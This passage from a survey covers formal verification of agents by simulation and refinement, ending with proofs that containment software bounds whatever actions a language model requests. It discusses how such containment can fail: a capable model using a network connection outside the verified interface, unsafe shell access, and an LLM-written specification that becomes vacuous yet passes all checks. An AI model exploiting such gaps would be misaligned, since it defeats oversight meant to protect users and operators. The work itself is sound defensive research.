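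To check that the BUnity agent simulates the BUpL agent, Aştefănoaei and de Boer run the two side by side in a product, where each state pairs a BUpL state with a BUnity state. Whenever the BUpL agent acts, the BUnity agent has to perform the same action. If it cannot, the pair is a deadlock. The original plan causes no deadlock. If we add a third move that puts C back on the floor, the product reaches a deadlock after the second move, because the BUnity agent may not move anything once the tower is finished.

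Applying a repair rule is an internal step that the BUnity agent does not have to match, so this is a weak simulation. The BUnity agent chooses freely among its actions, but each action leads to exactly one new set of beliefs, so the abstract model is deterministic. Forward simulation is complete for deterministic abstract models, so a deadlock always means that the BUpL agent can do something the BUnity agent cannot, not that the wrong relation was chosen.

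In a second version of the example, both agents can also clean the floor, and they could ignore the tower forever. Aştefănoaei and de Boer exclude such runs with fairness conditions. Under weak fairness, an action that stays possible from some point on must happen again and again. Under strong fairness, the same holds for an action that keeps becoming possible, even if it does not stay possible. The BUpL agent needs strong fairness for its plans because it can start the building plan only at certain moments.

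The check now requires every fair run of the BUpL agent to avoid deadlocks and to be fair for the BUnity agent too. Maude confirmed this in 0.67 seconds of processor time. It also confirmed that the BUnity agent eventually builds the tower if it is weakly fair, and found a run without weak fairness in which the agent never builds it. The guarantee that the tower is eventually built carries over to fair runs of the BUpL agent, because both agents start with the same beliefs and perform the same actions.

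Maude's model checker visits every pair of states, so it works only if there are finitely many. One belief about a counter and an action that increases it are enough to make the number infinite. Maude can still search these pairs for deadlocks, but it cannot show that there are none. Aştefănoaei and de Boer leave open how a BUnity agent with finitely many beliefs could represent a BUpL agent with infinitely many.

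A theorem prover is well suited to this problem. For a tower of any height, the proof obligation for "move" would be that the plan never moves a block once the tower is finished. To prove it, we would need an invariant that links the rest of the plan to the agent's current beliefs.

### Action theories and refinement mappings

The product is also limited because each visible action needs a counterpart with the same name. A good abstract model of a delivery robot might have a single action "deliver" for a sequence of steps. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) allows an abstract action to stand for a whole program.

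Their framework uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a history of actions. The initial situation is $S_0$, and $\mathit{do}(a, s)$ is the situation after action $a$ in situation $s$. Facts that can change, called fluents, take a situation as their last argument. An action theory states what is true in $S_0$, gives a precondition for each action, and contains one successor state axiom for each fluent. This axiom determines the fluent's value after any action from what was true before, as in this example:

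$$\mathit{Delivered}(x, \mathit{do}(a, s)) \;\Leftrightarrow\; a = \mathit{deliver}(x) \,\vee\, \mathit{Delivered}(x, s)$$

The axiom also covers actions that leave the fluent alone, so nobody has to write separate equations for unchanged facts.

An action theory can leave facts open. A model of the theory is one complete way the world could be that fits the theory. If the theory leaves open whether a shipment has priority, the shipment has priority in some models and not in others. Each model is a transition system, so the framework relates two collections of transition systems instead of two individual systems.

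A refinement mapping $m$ links the theories by translating abstract actions into programs written in ConGolog, a language for programming agents in the situation calculus. These programs can perform concrete actions in sequence, test conditions, choose between alternatives, pick a suitable object, and repeat steps. GPT-4o was not asked to supply such a translation for its planning abstractions.

A bisimulation relative to $m$ pairs abstract situations with concrete ones. In each pair, every abstract fluent must have the same truth value in the abstract situation as its translation has in the concrete one. If an abstract action is possible, the concrete program that implements it must be able to run to completion and reach a situation paired with the result of the action. Conversely, whenever the program can run to completion, the action must be possible and its result must be paired with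 the situation the program reaches. The abstract theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the concrete theory has such a bisimulation with some model of the abstract theory.

Nobody could check this definition model by model. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to three conditions on the concrete theory:

1. The initial facts of the abstract theory, once translated, follow from the concrete theory.
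2. In every situation $s$ that the agent can reach by running the programs of abstract actions, the translated precondition of each abstract action $A$ is true exactly when its program can run to completion:
$$m(\mathit{Pre}_A)[s] \;\Leftrightarrow\; \exists s'.\; \mathit{Do}(m(A), s, s')$$
3. Whenever the program of $A$ leads from such a situation $s$ to $s'$, the translated successor state axioms correctly predict every abstract fluent in $s'$.

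These conditions serve the same purpose as the earlier proof obligations for initial states and actions. The main difference is that the second condition must hold in both directions, because the relation is a bisimulation.

### A delivery by route B

Banihashemi and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a shipment that has to travel from a warehouse to a café. The abstract theory has three routes, A, B and C, each of which passes through one intermediate place. The concrete theory has individual roads, some weather and a delivery procedure. Part of the mapping looks like this:

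| Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|
| Take route B from $o$ to $d$ | Check that route B connects $o$ to $d$, take some road from $o$ to the place L3, then some road from L3 to $d$ |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| The shipment has priority | The weather is bad or it is an express shipment |
| The shipment is delivered | It is unloaded and someone has signed for it |

The abstract theory bars priority shipments from route B. The concrete theory does not include priority, but it forbids taking a road to L3 if the weather is bad or the shipment is express, because the delivery would probably be late. We can check the second condition for route B by hand. The translated precondition has four parts: $o$ and $d$ are different places, the shipment is at $o$, route B connects $o$ to $d$, and it is false that the weather is bad or the shipment is express.

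Suppose first that all four are true. The program's initial check succeeds because route B connects the two places. There is a road from $o$ to L3, and the agent may take it because the weather is good and the shipment is not express. It may then take a road from L3 to $d$, because the restriction does not apply to that road. So the program can run to completion.

Now suppose that the program can run. Its initial check shows that route B connects $o$ to $d$. No route on this map connects a place to itself, so $o$ and $d$ are different places. The first road started at $o$, so the shipment was there. That road led to L3, so the weather was good and the shipment was not express. So all four parts of the precondition are true.

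The first half of the argument assumed that the roads are open. Road e is closed in the example, but the routes remain usable without it. We also need to know that no other road is ever closed. This is an inductive invariant because it holds in the initial facts and no action opens or closes roads.

The proof also depends on how "priority" is translated. Suppose the designer had translated it as "the weather is bad". The shipment in the example is express and the weather is good, so the translated precondition would be true once the shipment has taken route A and reached the start of route B. But the concrete theory still forbids the road to L3, so the second condition fails. If "priority" meant only "express", the condition would hold, because the weather is good at the start and no action changes it, but it would fail if someone added a change in the weather to the concrete theory.

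### What "sound" promises

Here, a sound abstraction guarantees that if the abstract theory implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves a goal, the agent can carry out the corresponding programs and achieve the translated goal. For the shipment, one abstract plan is to take route A, take route C and deliver. The agent can carry it out by taking four roads, unloading and getting a signature. This guarantee is stronger than the one in much of computer science, where an abstraction is sound if it allows at least everything that the concrete system can do.

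Banihashemi and colleagues prove that the agent can work out the steps for each abstract action separately. However it carries out one action, the next remains possible, so it never has to revise an earlier choice. This typically shrinks the search for a concrete plan by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the abstract plan. One condition is that the agent knows all the relevant facts, since the right steps may depend on any that the concrete theory leaves open.

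A sound abstraction may still contain less information than the concrete theory. In the example, the abstract theory does not specify whether the shipment has priority, so it allows route A followed by route B, which the concrete theory rules out. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstraction complete if each of its models has a matching concrete model. The delivery abstraction becomes complete once we add that the shipment has priority and list exactly which places each route connects.

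Safety properties need more care than plans, because the bisimulation compares situations only before and after complete abstract actions. A shipment is briefly unsigned after the agent unloads it, and no abstract situation represents this moment. A proof about the abstract theory therefore cannot show that the agent never leaves a shipment without a signature. If the concrete theory also lets the agent turn round halfway along a route, the abstract actions do not cover that behaviour. Banihashemi and colleagues state a condition that excludes such gaps by requiring every possible sequence of concrete actions to be the beginning of some sequence of abstract actions. Even under this condition, what happens in the middle of an abstract action has to be checked separately.

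The mapping can also be used in reverse, to describe in abstract terms what a running agent is doing. This works only if the programs for different abstract actions have no executions in common. If one action can mean C or D and another D or E, an observer who sees D cannot tell which action the agent chose. Each program must also perform at least one step, and it must not be able to continue once completed. Under these conditions, an observer who sees the agent take the two roads of route A can conclude that it has completed route A and cannot deliver yet.

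### Turning the conditions into formulas for Z3

An SMT solver still cannot check the second and third conditions, because they refer to all situations that any sequence of programs can reach and to the results of running a program. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) replaces them with conditions that the solver Z3 can check.

Generalized planning is the search for one plan that solves a whole class of problems. For example, the plan "while block A is not clear, take the top block above it and put it on the table" works for towers of any height. The abstract models again consist of yes-or-no facts and counters. Cui and colleagues define soundness with one simulation in each direction instead of a single bisimulation, but their exact conditions closely resemble the three above. Further conditions ensure that programs terminate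 and that the abstract goal implies the concrete one.

Their first change replaces reachability with state constraints, which the user supplies. These are invariants, formulas that should be true in every situation the agent can reach, and Z3 has to prove the conditions for all states that satisfy them. The tool generates no task that proves the constraints, so it can accept an unsound abstraction if one of them is false in some reachable state. It is therefore worth proving the constraints separately.

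The second change removes programs by regression, which turns a statement about the situation after an action into an equivalent statement about the situation before it. The successor state axioms make this a matter of substitution. Take the program for "deliver", which unloads the shipment and then gets a signature. We want to know when it can run and leave the shipment unloaded and signed for, and we work backwards:

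1. Getting a signature makes "signed" true, and it is possible only if the shipment is unloaded. Before this step, the shipment therefore has to be unloaded.
2. Unloading makes "unloaded" true, and it is possible only if the shipment is at its destination. Before this step, the shipment therefore has to be at its destination.

The result no longer mentions the program. It is also exactly the translated precondition of "deliver", which proves the second condition for this action.

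Programs that contain choices need two versions of regression. One produces a formula that is true if some run of the program leads to the desired result, and the other produces a formula that is true if every run does. For a choice between two programs, the first version joins their formulas with "or" and the second with "and". Both versions are necessary because an abstract action has a single outcome, so every run of the program that implements it must leave the same abstract facts true.

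The third change is needed because Z3 does not support counting expressions such as "the number of blocks above A". The counters in these abstract models only go up or down by one. To prove that a counter goes up by one, Cui and colleagues require that exactly one object gains the counted property and no object loses it, which can be stated with ordinary quantifiers.

"Above" is the transitive closure of "on", which first-order formulas cannot define exactly. Regression still works, because after the agent takes block D off block E, "above" is the transitive closure of the old "on" without the pair (D, E). The tool introduces a new relation for this closure and gives Z3 the axioms for its transitivity and minimality.

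The method requires each abstract action to be deterministic. The action's program must also contain no loops, because regression through a loop may never end. The plan as a whole can contain loops, as the one for clearing block A does.

### Clearing a block

Cui and colleagues use the problem of clearing block A, which they call ClearA, as their main example. The concrete model has two actions, taking a clear block off another and putting a held block on the table. The abstract model has one fact $H$, "the agent is holding a block", and one counter $n$, the number of blocks above A. It starts with $n > 0$ and $H$ false, and the goal is $n = 0$. There are two abstract actions:

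| Abstract action | Possible if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "pick above" | $H$ is false and $n > 0$ | $H$ becomes true, $n$ goes down by 1 |
| "put aside" | $H$ is true | $H$ becomes false |

We can take the program for "pick above" to be "choose a clear block above A and take it off the block below", and the program for "put aside" to be "put the held block on the table". The conditions then require the following.

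In the initial state of the concrete model, some block is above A, A is on the table and the agent holds nothing. These conditions imply the translations of $n > 0$ and "not $H$".

"Pick above" must be possible exactly when the agent holds nothing and some block is above A. If the program can run, both conditions are true, assuming that the agent can hold only one block. To prove the converse, we must find a clear block above A. Every real tower has a top block, but the axioms do not imply this, because they also permit an infinitely high tower. We therefore need a state constraint requiring that if any block is above A, some clear block is above A.

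"Pick above" must also lower $n$ by exactly one. Suppose the agent takes block $x$ off block $y$. We have to prove three facts:

- Block $x$ is no longer above A. It stood only on $y$, so it now stands on nothing.
- Every other block above A is still above A. The chain of blocks between it and A cannot pass through $x$, because $x$ was clear and so had nothing on it.
- No new block is above A, because removing a pair from "on" cannot create a new chain.

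The first two facts depend on further state constraints, namely that a block stands on at most one other block and that nothing stands on a clear block. "Pick above" makes $H$ true because the agent then holds $x$. "Put aside" does not affect which blocks are above A, and it makes $H$ false because the agent held only one block.

For the goal, $n = 0$ must imply that A is clear. This follows from the constraint that A is always on the table and that a block on the table with nothing on it is clear.

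The abstract plan is to repeat "pick above" and "put aside" until $n = 0$, which must happen because $n$ goes down each time. Since the abstraction is sound, this plan clears A of any finite number of blocks.

### Seven proofs and no failures

Cui and colleagues tested their tool on seven problems, and it verified all seven abstractions with a limit of 10 seconds for each task sent to Z3. The times below are totals for all tasks, which is why one exceeds the limit.

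| Problem | What the agent has to do | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ClearA | Remove all blocks above A | 4.17 |
| Gripper | Carry all balls to another room with two grippers | 7.00 |
| Logistics | Load goods in one place and take them to another | 6.01 |
| OnAB | Put A on B when they start in different towers | 10.22 |
| GetLast | Go through a linked list to the end | 3.53 |
| FindA | Find a given element in a linked list | 3.54 |
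| Corner | Walk to one corner of a rectangular grid | 3.64 |

The abstractions for ClearA, Gripper and OnAB came from earlier work by Blai Bonet and colleagues, whose method learns abstractions from sample problems and guarantees them only for those samples. The proofs extend the guarantee to every problem that satisfies the concrete theory and the state constraints. The other four abstractions were written by hand.

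The tool returns "True" if Z3 proved every task, "Unknown" if Z3 ran out of time, and "False" if some task failed in another way. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so "False" does not prove that an abstraction is unsound. In ClearA, for example, if the user omits the constraint about clear blocks above A, the task for "pick above" fails because of a tower without a top. The abstraction is still sound, since no such tower exists.

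The rule for counters can also reject a sound abstraction. Suppose an agent hands in one voucher and receives two others. The number of vouchers goes up by one, as in the abstract model, but the agent's collection has undergone three changes, one removal and two additions. The rule requires exactly one change, so this task fails.

It is unclear how often such rejections occur in practice, because none of the seven problems produced "False" or "Unknown". Cui and colleagues also report no test with a deliberately faulty abstraction. Such a test would take little effort and would guard against vacuous proofs. For example, the abstraction for ClearA could be changed to claim that "put aside" also lowers $n$, and the tool should then not return "True".

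### Later verifiers for planning

*An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) presents a method for constructing the abstract model automatically. The method takes a single planning problem in which similar objects can be grouped and counted, and produces an abstract model whose counters change by one at a time. The paper proves that the abstract models it produces are sound and complete, so they don't need separate proofs, and describes the method as the first automatic one with both guarantees. For problems outside this class, someone still has to propose an abstraction and verify it.

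In their survey of later work, Banihashemi and colleagues describe a tool, published by Kailun Luo in 2023, that checks whether a suitable abstract model exists for a concrete model with finitely many states. The user supplies only the concrete model and a refinement mapping without loops. Luo imagines an observer who sees only the abstract actions. Two concrete states are indistinguishable to this observer if the same abstract actions can lead to both. For the abstract model to be deterministic, two such states must agree on every abstract fact, since otherwise the same abstract actions could have different results.

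Checking whether an abstraction exists thus reduces to checking what the observer knows. Luo expresses this question in CTLK, a logic of time and knowledge, and passes it to the model checker MCMAS, which handled medium-sized planning problems in reasonable time. MCMAS does not construct the abstract model, but if the check fails, the designer knows to change the mapping before attempting any proof. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either splitting an abstract action whose program has several outcomes or replacing the abstract facts with coarser ones that do not distinguish between the outcomes.

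For models with infinitely many states, Banihashemi and colleagues recommend general theorem provers for first-order or higher-order logic. An alternative is to restrict the theory so that only a limited number of facts are true at any moment. This makes a large class of properties decidable, even though the agent may meet infinitely many objects over time. Banihashemi and colleagues also propose a formal definition for the task they gave GPT-4o, which a verifier could use to check the answers.

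The framework now also covers agents that learn facts by sensing while they act. A sound abstraction stays sound if the agent always learns at least as much in the concrete model as in the abstract one. For actions with uncertain outcomes, the extended framework separates the agent's choice from the environment's reaction. If the agent has an abstract strategy that always reaches the goal, and can always complete the abstract actions in the concrete model, it also has a concrete strategy that always reaches the goal.

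### GOAL agents in Isabelle

The methods described so far start from a formal description of the agent, which someone has to write if the agent is an ordinary program. Agent programming languages with a precise mathematical definition make this step easier. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced one such language, GOAL. A GOAL program specifies what the agent wants to be true, as well as what it believes and can do. The paper also provides a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs and uses it to prove an example program correct by hand.

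Alexander Birch Jensen of the Technical University of Denmark has moved this kind of proof into the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen argues that testing is not enough to show that tools for verifying agents are reliable, and that an interactive prover should guarantee it. *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) applies the approach to a standard test problem in which agents collect coloured blocks. Jensen continues the work of applying theorem proving to agent programs in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*.

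The proofs closely resemble those for UNITY, an older method for parallel programs that also inspired BUnity. Both use the operator "ensures". In UNITY, "$p$ ensures $q$" means that $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true, and that some action makes $q$ true. One can prove this by examining each action once, without reasoning about whole runs.

Jensen proves properties of the agent program without relating it to a simpler model. A simulation proof in Isabelle would begin with the same groundwork, because one must define every step a GOAL agent can take before comparing those steps with an abstract model. Model checking is an alternative for agents whose state space is small enough. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) applies it to vGOAL, a specification language based on GOAL and intended for safe autonomous decisions.

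## Software agents driven by language models

A GOAL program contains its agent's rules, so it supplies the concrete model. When a language model chooses the actions, the only rules are billions of numbers produced by training. In principle, one could write the function they define from prompts to answers as a formula, but a prover would have to reason about billions of multiplications, and nobody knows an invariant that would explain why the answers are acceptable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing formal verification techniques do not readily apply to language models, and instead bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A simulation proof would have to cover every prompt and be redone whenever the provider replaced the language model.

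A theorem prover can verify the software around a language model without verifying the model itself. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into an action, checks whether the action is allowed, and if so carries it out. This software has a precise meaning, and a proof about it needs no assumptions about which actions the model will request.

### Any action at any time

In Dafny, one can declare the language model as a method with no body that returns an action. The verifier can then assume only the type of the result, so it must prove every property for all values of that type. The term for this in verification languages is "havoc".

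Suppose a language model drives the purchasing agent and can request "buy" at any whole-number price $p$, including negative prices and prices far above the balance. The software pays if $1 \leq p \leq b$ and otherwise does nothing. To show that the balance never becomes negative, the prover has to establish this for every $p$:

$$b \geq 0 \wedge \bigl((1 \leq p \leq b \wedge b' = b - p) \vee (\neg(1 \leq p \leq b) \wedge b' = b)\bigr) \Rightarrow b' \geq 0$$

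The language model appears here only as the variable $p$, which adds almost no work for the prover. If the programmer forgets to compare the price with the balance, the solver finds a counterexample such as $b = 3$ and $p = 5$. The software has to handle every purchase request correctly, whether or not a real language model would make it.

This is an over-approximation, since a real language model makes only some of the possible requests. As usual, it works for safety properties only.

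### PocketFlow and its boundary events

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does one job, such as asking the language model a question or reading a file, and then returns an action. A loop runs the current node and follows the edge labelled with that action to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangGraph contain a similar loop. Moon and Varshney know of no earlier deductive verification of an agent framework.

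The action that the language model requests is distinct from the boundary event that follows, which is what the software does to the outside world. If the software refuses a request, the event is "no effect". The language model may request anything, so the safety policy has to restrict events, not requests.

Both the abstract and the concrete model are transition systems whose steps carry an action $\alpha$ and an event. Every state must have at least one step for every action, even if it is only a refusal. The policies $\Pi_A$ (abstract) and $\Pi_C$ (concrete) each judge a whole step, including the states before and after it. The proof needs a relation $R$ between concrete and abstract states and a relation $Q$ between concrete and abstract events, which must meet three conditions:

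1. **Initial states.** $R$ relates the two initial states.
2. **Steps.** Suppose $R(c, m)$ holds and the concrete model has a step from $c$ to $c'$ with action $\alpha$ and event $e$. Then the abstract model has a step from $m$ to some $m'$ with the same action and an event $f$, such that $R(c', m')$ and $Q(e, f)$ hold.
3. **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies $\Pi_A$, the concrete step satisfies $\Pi_C$.

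The conditions on initial states and steps define a forward simulation. The safety condition applies the linking requirement to steps instead of states, and it guards against a careless choice of $Q$. For example, if $Q$ relates every concrete event to "no effect", an abstract model that can refuse any request can match every concrete step by refusing. The safety condition then fails, because a refusal satisfies any sensible policy but reading a forbidden file does not.

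### The soundness theorem

Suppose that every step of the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_A$, whatever sequence of actions it receives, and that the three conditions above hold. Then, by the theorem, every step of the concrete model satisfies $\Pi_C$, however the actions are chosen.

For the proof, take any way of choosing actions, which can be any function from the history so far to the next action. (If the choice is random, fix the outcomes of the random draws first.) This gives a concrete run with actions $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$

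As in the basic simulation proof, the conditions on initial states and steps ensure that the concrete run has a matching abstract run, here with the same actions. Every step of the abstract run satisfies $\Pi_A$, because the first assumption covers every sequence of actions. By the safety condition, every step of the concrete run satisfies $\Pi_C$.

Allowing arbitrary actions in the abstract model is useful here. If the abstract model were safe only for reasonable sequences of actions, someone would have to prove that the language model produces only such sequences.

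### The proof in Dafny

Moon and Varshney use abstraction functions for both states and events. The main lemmas are these:

| Lemma | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `RefinementInit` | An initial concrete state satisfies the invariant and maps to an initial abstract state |
| `RefinementNext` | A concrete step from a state that satisfies the invariant preserves it and maps to an abstract step |
| `TraceRefinesSpec` | A whole concrete run maps to an abstract run with the same actions |
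| `SpecSafetyAlongTrace` | The abstract policy holds throughout that run |
| `SpecSafetyLiftsToImpl` | The concrete policy therefore holds throughout the original run |

The final theorem, `ContainmentVerificationSoundness`, combines the last three. The invariant states, among other things, that the step count stays within its limit and equals the length of the recorded history.

The interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules. The agent may read files only under a configured workspace folder, call only tools on an allowed list, and take steps only until it reaches a fixed limit. The theorem expresses these rules as facts about what the software has recorded:

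- Every path in `read_paths` starts with `workspace_root`.
- Every entry in `tool_calls` is in `allowed_tools`.
- `step_count` is at most `max_steps`.

The rule about tools restricts which tools the agent calls, but not what it asks them to do. The rule about files concerns only the beginning of a path. If the workspace folder is `/work`, the path `/work-old/notes.txt` also starts with `/work`, even though it is outside that folder, so the rule works as intended only if the software writes paths in a suitable form.

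The Dafny compiler translates the verified program into Python and replaces the method without a body with a call to Python code that passes on the language model's actions. The guarantee therefore applies to the generated program, and using PocketFlow's original code instead requires a separate argument that the two behave alike. Moon and Varshney also tested the generated program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

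### Four runs

Two language models did the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the models and the proof, and repaired failed proofs.

A language model that is given the code may write a policy that merely describes what the code does. The proof then succeeds even if the code is unsafe. Moon and Varshney therefore withhold the code from the step that writes the policy, a restriction they call an information barrier. That step receives only a description of the interface and a template for the properties. Later steps have access to the code but cannot change the policy.

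They tried the procedure on two PocketFlow programs, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, running each with and without the barrier. Dafny proved every obligation in all four runs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a program's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because the policy-writing step also had to read the code.

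For the file-reading program, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification included a few details of the code, such as an extra condition on the history, but still restricted the program. The document program had a different result, which the checks for vacuous proofs did not catch.

### Vacuous proofs and three gates

A prover's verdict does not reveal a vacuous proof, one whose statement demands nothing of the system. Moon and Varshney therefore require every specification to pass three gates before the final verification:

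1. **Type-checking.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
2. **A gutted proof must fail.** The pipeline reduces the invariant to the bare requirement that the state is well-formed, and empties the proofs of the lemmas. If Dafny still accepts the result, the theorem apparently needed no argument about the system.
3. **A mutated proof must fail.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. If Dafny accepts that too, the specification cannot tell a correct proof from a faulty one.

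The robot with its dock would pass the second gate. Its gutted proof lacks the invariant $b \geq x$, so the obligation for "back" fails, as it should. The original purchasing agent would fail the gate even though its theorem is meaningful, because all its obligations can be proved without an invariant and a solver would accept an empty proof. Failing this gate is therefore a reason to examine a theorem more closely, but does not show that the theorem is vacuous.

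Passing all three gates doesn't establish the opposite either. The document program may read only documents on an allowed list, and it records the ones it reads in a field called `docs_read`. The property template had no such field, and its closest match was the pair `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

With the barrier, the language model treated documents as tools. Each document the program read became an entry in `tool_calls`, and the policy required that entry to be on the allowed list. The rule correctly restricted which documents the program could read, although the names were misleading.

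Without the barrier, the language model distinguished documents from tools and left `tool_calls` unchanged in every step. The list was always empty, so "every entry in `tool_calls` is allowed" was true of every state, and the theorem no longer restricted which documents the program could read. This specification still passed all three gates, because the gutted and mutated proofs failed in other parts.

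Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each policy rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. One could ask a prover to prove that `tool_calls` is always empty, and reject the specification if it succeeds. Each rule has to be checked separately, because a single demanding rule is enough to make the gutted proof fail.

### Does the language model's capability matter?

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not depend on how capable the language model is or how it was trained. This is true of the theorem, in which the model is only a source of actions, so a company can switch to a newer model without redoing any proofs.

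The theorem applies to a deployed agent only under assumptions that no prover has checked. One is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the typed interface. The proof does not cover direct access to files or the network, faults in the operating system, or interference between programs running at the same time. The theorem also assumes that Dafny, its compiler, and the software that turns the language model's text into typed actions work correctly.

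Whether these assumptions hold depends on the software, not on the language model, but the model may well affect what happens when one of them is false. For example, if the agent's computer has a network connection that the interface does not include, a weak language model may never use it, while a more capable one might use it during an ordinary task. Checking the assumptions is therefore more important with a capable model, even though the proof stays the same. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if an assumption fails.

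The other main assumption is that the policy matches what people meant. The three rules apply to one event at a time, so they permit any combination of permitted events. If the allowed tools include one that sends email, the rules permit every email the agent could write. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness, because these depend on what the text means. Dantas and colleagues see the translation from natural language as a main open problem for policies that language models derive from a user's request.

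Other proofs of this kind have similar limits. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves safety for every sequence of requests that an adversarial language model could generate, assuming that the system correctly translates natural language into formal terms. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its derivations and separately lists the conditions a deployment must meet for the results to apply. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, notes that Lean certifies the formal statements but not whether they match the deployed software.

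### When the interface is a shell

The guarantee is also weaker when the interface is wider, and a shell makes it very wide because it runs any command the agent types. If "shell" were on the list of allowed tools, the theorem would still hold, but the rule about tools would permit every command. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee would then be no stronger than the restrictions on the shell itself.

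It is hard to restrict a shell by looking at its commands, because a command such as "run this script" does not show which files the script will use. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks what the command does instead. The system runs the command in an isolated copy of the file system, records its calls to the operating system, and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The command's changes take effect only if the policy permits these actions.

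The policy language and the effects of the abstract actions are defined in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that a refused action leaves the security state unchanged. Users can also prove that their own policy keeps a chosen condition true over action sequences of any length.

The translation into abstract actions is not proved, but it is designed to err on the safe side. If a script reads one file and later writes another, the system treats this as a copy, even if the contents are unrelated. The missing simulation obligation is that every flow of data in a real command has a matching abstract action. Proving it would require a formal model of the operating system's calls.

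Sistla and colleagues test the translation instead. A program generates random sequences of file operations whose abstract actions are known in advance. It carries out each operation with a randomly chosen real mechanism and compares the policy's decision and the final state with the expected ones. The whole system blocked every attack in two benchmarks for coding agents whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. These results are good evidence that the translation works for typical commands, but unlike the theorem about PocketFlow, which covers every action, they do not cover every possible command.

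### A simulation between two policies

People often change an agent's permissions, and a simulation relation can show that a change does not break anything that used to work. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) study permissions that get used up. Suppose an agent's list of permissions lets it delete B once and A once, in that order on the list, and the software uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to "A or B", deleting A uses up that permission and leaves only the one for A, so the wider permission stops the agent from then deleting B.

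To rule this out, the new list has to simulate the old one. Whenever the old list allows an action, the new list must allow it too, and the permissions left in the two lists afterwards must still be related. If the change only raises some limits, a suitable relation is that each permission has at least as many uses left in the new list as in the old one.

Suppose the old list selects permission $j$. That permission also fits and has uses left in the new list, so the new list selects $j$ or an earlier one. If it selects $j$, both lists lose one use of $j$ and the relation still holds. If it selects an earlier permission $k$, the old list must have had no uses of $k$ left, because otherwise it would have selected $k$. The new list had at least one use of $k$, so after losing one it still has at least as many as the old list, which has none.

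For some other changes, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. If Lean rejects the relation, that does not show that the change breaks a required workflow, because a different relation might work. Shivakumar and colleagues tested their checks on 51 changes they had written themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that did not.

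A policy change can preserve every old workflow and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two keeps every old workflow working but also lets the agent send the report twice. A separate tool therefore searches for forbidden runs up to a chosen length. If it finds neither a forbidden run nor a useful one, it returns "VACUOUS" instead of "safe", because a policy that refuses everything also has no forbidden runs.

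The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and that tools return the same results under both lists. They also assume that the Python code correctly translates policies and passes calls to Lean.

### Lean4Agent, TraceFix and RefineAct

Three other systems apply formal methods to agents driven by language models, but prove much less about the running agent. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan an agent will follow. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks how several agents coordinate. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) checks each action shortly before it happens.

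| Work | Proved or model checked in advance | Only monitored or tested | Simulation relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every modelled event obeys the policy, whatever the language model requests | The compiled Python program, with sample actions | Yes, between an abstract and a concrete model of the framework |
| Wang and colleagues | The steps of a workflow fit together if the language model does each one as described | Whether it did, checked after the run | None |
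| Xia and colleagues | The coordination protocol has no deadlocks, within fixed bounds | Whether agents use only the declared channels and locks | None between the protocol and the running agents |
| Batole and colleagues | Nothing about the agent's behaviour | Each action, against a plan that a language model wrote | None |

In Lean4Agent, a workflow is a graph of instructions for a language model. Another language model annotates each instruction with what must be true before it and what should be true afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish whatever a later step needs. In one workflow, a step for checking a software fix relied on evidence from an earlier step, but no step had access to the previous conversation. Lean found this gap before anyone ran the workflow.

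The proof assumes that the language model can do what each instruction asks, whereas Moon and Varshney's approach assumes nothing about the language model. As worded, the assumption is only that a step can produce the desired result, not that it always will, so the proof does not guarantee that any particular run succeeds. Lean, ordinary programs and a language model acting as judge check after a run whether each step produced the desired result. Of 1,460 annotations, 158 needed the judge.

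The checks still help to find better workflows. On 50 hard programming problems, workflows that passed the checks solved an average of 58.3% across five language models, compared with 43.5% for workflows that failed. The comparison covered only three workflows of each kind, but repairing a failed workflow also raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62%.

In **TraceFix**, a language model designs a protocol for several agents that share resources and send each other messages. The model checker TLC explores the protocol and returns a counterexample if, for example, the agents can all get stuck waiting for each other. The language model then repairs the protocol. All 48 test protocols eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt. The protocol allows every option where an agent must decide, so TLC treats the language model's decisions as arbitrary, much as Moon and Varshney do.

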